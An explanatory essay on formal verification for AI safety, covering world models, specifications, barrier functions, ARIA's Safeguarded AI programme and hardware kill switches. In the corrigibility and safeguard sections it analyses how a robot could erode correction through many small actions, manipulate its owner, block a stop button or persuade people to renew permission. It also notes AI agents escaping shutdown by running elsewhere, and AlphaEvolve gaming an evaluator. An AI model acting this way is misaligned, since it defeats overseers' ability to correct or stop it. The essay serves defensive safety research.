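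No mathematician had read the short version from beginning to end when it appeared. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo checked it with several tools and found no errors, and he has also been writing an account for human readers. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) describes a 265-page draft that still lacks readable proofs of several intermediate results. Mathematicians can therefore rely on the theorem now and work out later why it is true.

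A proof is also much harder to game than a set of tests. AlphaEvolve could exploit an evaluator that checked whether a quantity was positive only at separate points, but a proof has to cover every point. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple gives this as a reason to train AI models with a trusted kernel. The advantage disappears if the statement to be proved is written incorrectly, because a strong search may find a valid proof of the wrong thing.

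### World model, specification and verifier

A checker can judge a proof from its text alone, but the safety of an action depends on what happens afterwards. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose to extend output checking to such cases with three components:

- A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world, and how uncertain those effects are. It is part of the checking system and separate from whatever the AI has learned.
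- A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable.
- A *verifier* produces evidence that people can audit, such as a proof that the AI meets the specification in the world model, or an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

The AI can remain uninterpretable. Dalrymple and colleagues want more than testing because tests only weakly limit how often rare failures could occur. They suggest that a car which drives a million miles without a safety driver stepping in probably fails less than once per million miles. Even that estimate is too optimistic, since a car that averages one failure per million miles has a 37% chance of driving a million without any. The estimate also holds only while conditions stay the same, and other drivers may start to behave differently around such cars.

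A small example shows how the three components fit together. Suppose the household robot is rolling at *v* metres per second towards a person *d* metres away, and its brakes reduce its speed by 2 metres per second every second. It then needs *v*²/4 metres to stop. Let

*h* = *d* − *v*²/4

If the robot reached the person while still moving, *d* would be 0 and *h* would be negative, so the specification requires that *h* never fall below 0. While the robot brakes, *h* stays constant because the stopping distance shrinks as fast as the gap. So engineers can put a few lines of code between the learned network and the wheels. The code allows a proposed speed if *h* will still be at least 0 at the next check, and otherwise it brakes. If *h* starts at 0 or more, the robot never hits the person, whatever the network proposes.

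The quantity *h* is a barrier function, which is one kind of certificate. A certificate is a mathematical object whose existence guarantees the property. For a neural network that controls a power grid, nobody may be able to write a certificate by hand. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, suggests training one instead. An AI finds the certificate, and a small trusted program checks it, which is easier than finding it.

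This guarantee assumes that the person stands still, the brakes work and the sensors measure *d* correctly. If a child runs at the robot, the proof is still valid for the world model, but the world model no longer describes the kitchen.

### What Safeguarded AI and similar projects have shown

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) began funding this approach in 2024 through its Safeguarded AI programme, with Dalrymple as the first programme director. ARIA planned to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would use world models and proofs to reduce the risks of other AI agents. The agency hoped for the kind of guarantees that people expect of nuclear power and passenger aviation.

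In November 2025, ARIA cancelled its selection of a team to develop the programme's machine-learning part, for which it had set aside £18 million. Dalrymple explained that AI companies' models were improving so fast that they would probably soon have most of the necessary skills. ARIA redirected the money to tools for writing and checking formal models, specifications and proofs. By May 2026, Ammann, who now directs the programme, also thought timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme now starts with applications in cybersecurity and runs until the end of 2027. In 2025, Dalrymple's leading candidate for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall for the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control.

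That goal is narrower than a gatekeeper for powerful AI, but there is better evidence that it is achievable. Dalrymple points to HACMS, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, which showed about a decade earlier that formal verification can make software meaningfully secure. Amazon's cloud division has used Lean to verify Cedar, a language for rules about who may access what. Its engineers proved security properties of a model of Cedar. According to Lean's website, they then ran the model and the production code on the same inputs and compared the results. So even in a system made entirely of software, the evidence that the proof applies to the code customers use comes from testing.

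### Is the world too complicated to model?

An obvious objection is that no model of a home, let alone an economy, will be accurate enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty. Suppose it is wrong with probability at most *ε* at each step. If an AI provably meets the specification in the model for *n* steps, it meets it in the real world with probability at least

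(1 − *ε*)<sup>n</sup>

The reply is correct, but the guarantee can weaken quickly. With *ε* = 0.0001, the formula gives only 37% after 10,000 steps, which a robot making ten decisions a second reaches in under 17 minutes.

People are especially hard to predict, and Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both highly accurate and interpretable. They suggest a model that allows a whole set of behaviours instead of predicting one, so the verifier has to show that the AI is safe for all of them. For the rolling robot, the model could allow a person to approach at any speed up to 3 metres per second. A robot moving at 1 metre per second would then have to start braking 1.75 metres away instead of 0.25 metres. It would be safer around running children because it would always have stopped before any contact, but it would often have to move very slowly through a busy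 kitchen.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI that can reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans must be able to predict their results, so sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This argument is less convincing because the accurate model might exist only inside the opaque system. Even a model extracted from the system's choices could be wrong where nobody had checked it. A guarantee also has to cover every plan the AI might choose, while an attacker only needs to predict the results of one plan that works.

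Their last reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This helps because engineers can monitor the assumptions while the system runs and stop it when one fails, but the reply doesn't show that anyone can write down enough of them.

### Can a checker recognize harm?

The specification may be harder to write than the world model. Whether a chatbot's advice is harmful depends on many facts about the person who follows it, and people disagree about borderline cases. The specification could instead forbid advice that the chatbot believes is harmful, which would avoid the need to model those facts. But then the verifier would need a reliable way to extract beliefs from an opaque network.

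Dalrymple and colleagues point to existing proposals for formally defining harm, and suggest using several specifications at once or replacing a difficult concept with an easier proxy. Proxies work well in limited settings. For example, engineers routinely specify that a drone must stay within a certain region. In a home, a strict proxy can rule out useful work, since a robot that must stay a metre away from people can't hand anyone a cup.

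They also allow a specification written in logic whose concepts come from neural networks, and place it at level 4 on a safety scale from 0 to 7. The household robot's rule about moving slowly near a child is such a specification, so any reasoning shortcut in its learned concepts would also affect a proof about it. Ammann expects that as AI produces more of the proofs, trust will rest mainly on the specifications and assumptions, so people will have to check those most carefully.

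### A limit on force and a promise not to resist

Suppose the robot's makers want to guarantee that its arm never pushes with more than 50 newtons, roughly the weight of a 5-kilogram bag of rice. A written program can replace any larger command with 50:

command sent = min(command proposed, 50)

The command is at most 50, whatever the learned part proposes. A person can verify this by reading one line, without a model of the kitchen or the network.

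To limit the force of a collision with a child's hand, the checker also needs the arm's mass and speed and an assumption about how far the arm travels while stopping. A 4-kilogram arm moving at 1 metre per second has 2 joules of energy, and stopping it within a centimetre takes an average force of 200 newtons, even if the motors have switched off. Engineers can measure these quantities, so a useful guarantee is still realistic.

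Now suppose the makers want to guarantee corrigibility. Let *C* be the event that people succeed in correcting the robot if they try. A checker might require every action *a* to satisfy

Pr(*C* | *a*) ≥ Pr(*C* | do nothing) − *ε*

Ammann describes specifications of this general form, which limit the probability of a harmful outcome compared with doing nothing. For corrigibility, the right comparison is hard to choose. If *ε* is 0.001, the robot could take 1,000 actions that each pass the test and together reduce the chance of correction from 1 to 0. Comparing every action with the situation on the first morning would prevent this, but the robot would fail the test if its owner lost the remote control.

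The formula also leaves out manipulation. A robot that talks its owner out of correcting it hasn't changed what would happen if the owner tried. The checker could also count the chance that the owner tries, but then a robot that truthfully reported "I've already fixed the leak" might fail, because the news makes correction less likely. Separating honest information from manipulation requires knowing what the owner would have decided with a fair picture of the facts. Dalrymple and colleagues accept such hypothetical judgments in a specification, but somebody still has to model them. Allowing for every possible human response doesn't help, because it doesn't reveal which responses the robot caused.

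A property that concerns long-run effects may still be possible to check. The barrier function *h* turns a guarantee about the whole future into a test at each moment, because it falls to 0 while the robot can still stop. For corrigibility, an equivalent quantity would have to reach its limit while people could still regain control. It would depend on locked doors, flat batteries, programs that the robot had written for other machines, and what the owner believed. Engineers can measure *d* and *v* with a sensor, but it is unclear how they would measure this quantity.

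Violations are also harder to recognize afterwards. A force sensor's recording can show that the arm pushed too hard, but no recording of a single day can show that the owner would have pressed the stop button if the robot had behaved differently.

### A switch that the network can't reach

The makers can guarantee parts of corrigibility by building them outside the learned part. Suppose a physical circuit supplies power to the motors according to

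power = enabled AND NOT pressed

The learned network can influence only "enabled". Two of the four input combinations have the button pressed, and the power is off in both. Unlike the raised-hand rule, this circuit doesn't depend on a perception network, and it works even when the robot's beliefs about its owner are completely wrong.

The circuit works only if its switch opens, the motors have no other source of power, and the robot cannot tamper with the wiring. Engineers can reduce the risk of a switch failing to open by putting two in series. If each fails once in 1,000 presses and the failures are independent, both fail together once in a million. Dalrymple and colleagues describe the same calculation for redundant components in general. The failures would not be independent if overheating welded both switches shut. Cutting the power can also be unsafe because an arm may drop what it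 is holding, so some machines need a separate brake.

Other safeguards of this type cover different parts of the problem.

| Safeguard outside the learned part | What engineers can guarantee | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Stop button that cuts motor power | The motors lose power when somebody presses it | The robot keeps people from pressing it |
| Timer that cuts power unless somebody renews permission every hour | The robot stops within an hour of the last renewal | The robot persuades people to renew |
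| Access rules for the robot's software | The robot's own account can't change the checker or block an update | The robot persuades somebody with access to do it |
| Firewall | The robot's computer can connect only to listed addresses | The robot does harm through a listed address |

If people do nothing, the timer shuts the robot off, while the button leaves it running. A robot trying to keep running would therefore have to get its owner to act if it had a timer, but would only have to keep the owner distracted if it had a button.

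A power switch is less useful against an AI agent that exists only as software. When the agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity test reached another company's systems in July 2026, switching off the original computer wouldn't necessarily have stopped a program already running elsewhere. Shutdown can be guaranteed only if such agents are guaranteed to stay on machines that people can switch off. A verified firewall could provide part of that guarantee, as long as the connections it allows don't give the agents a way out.
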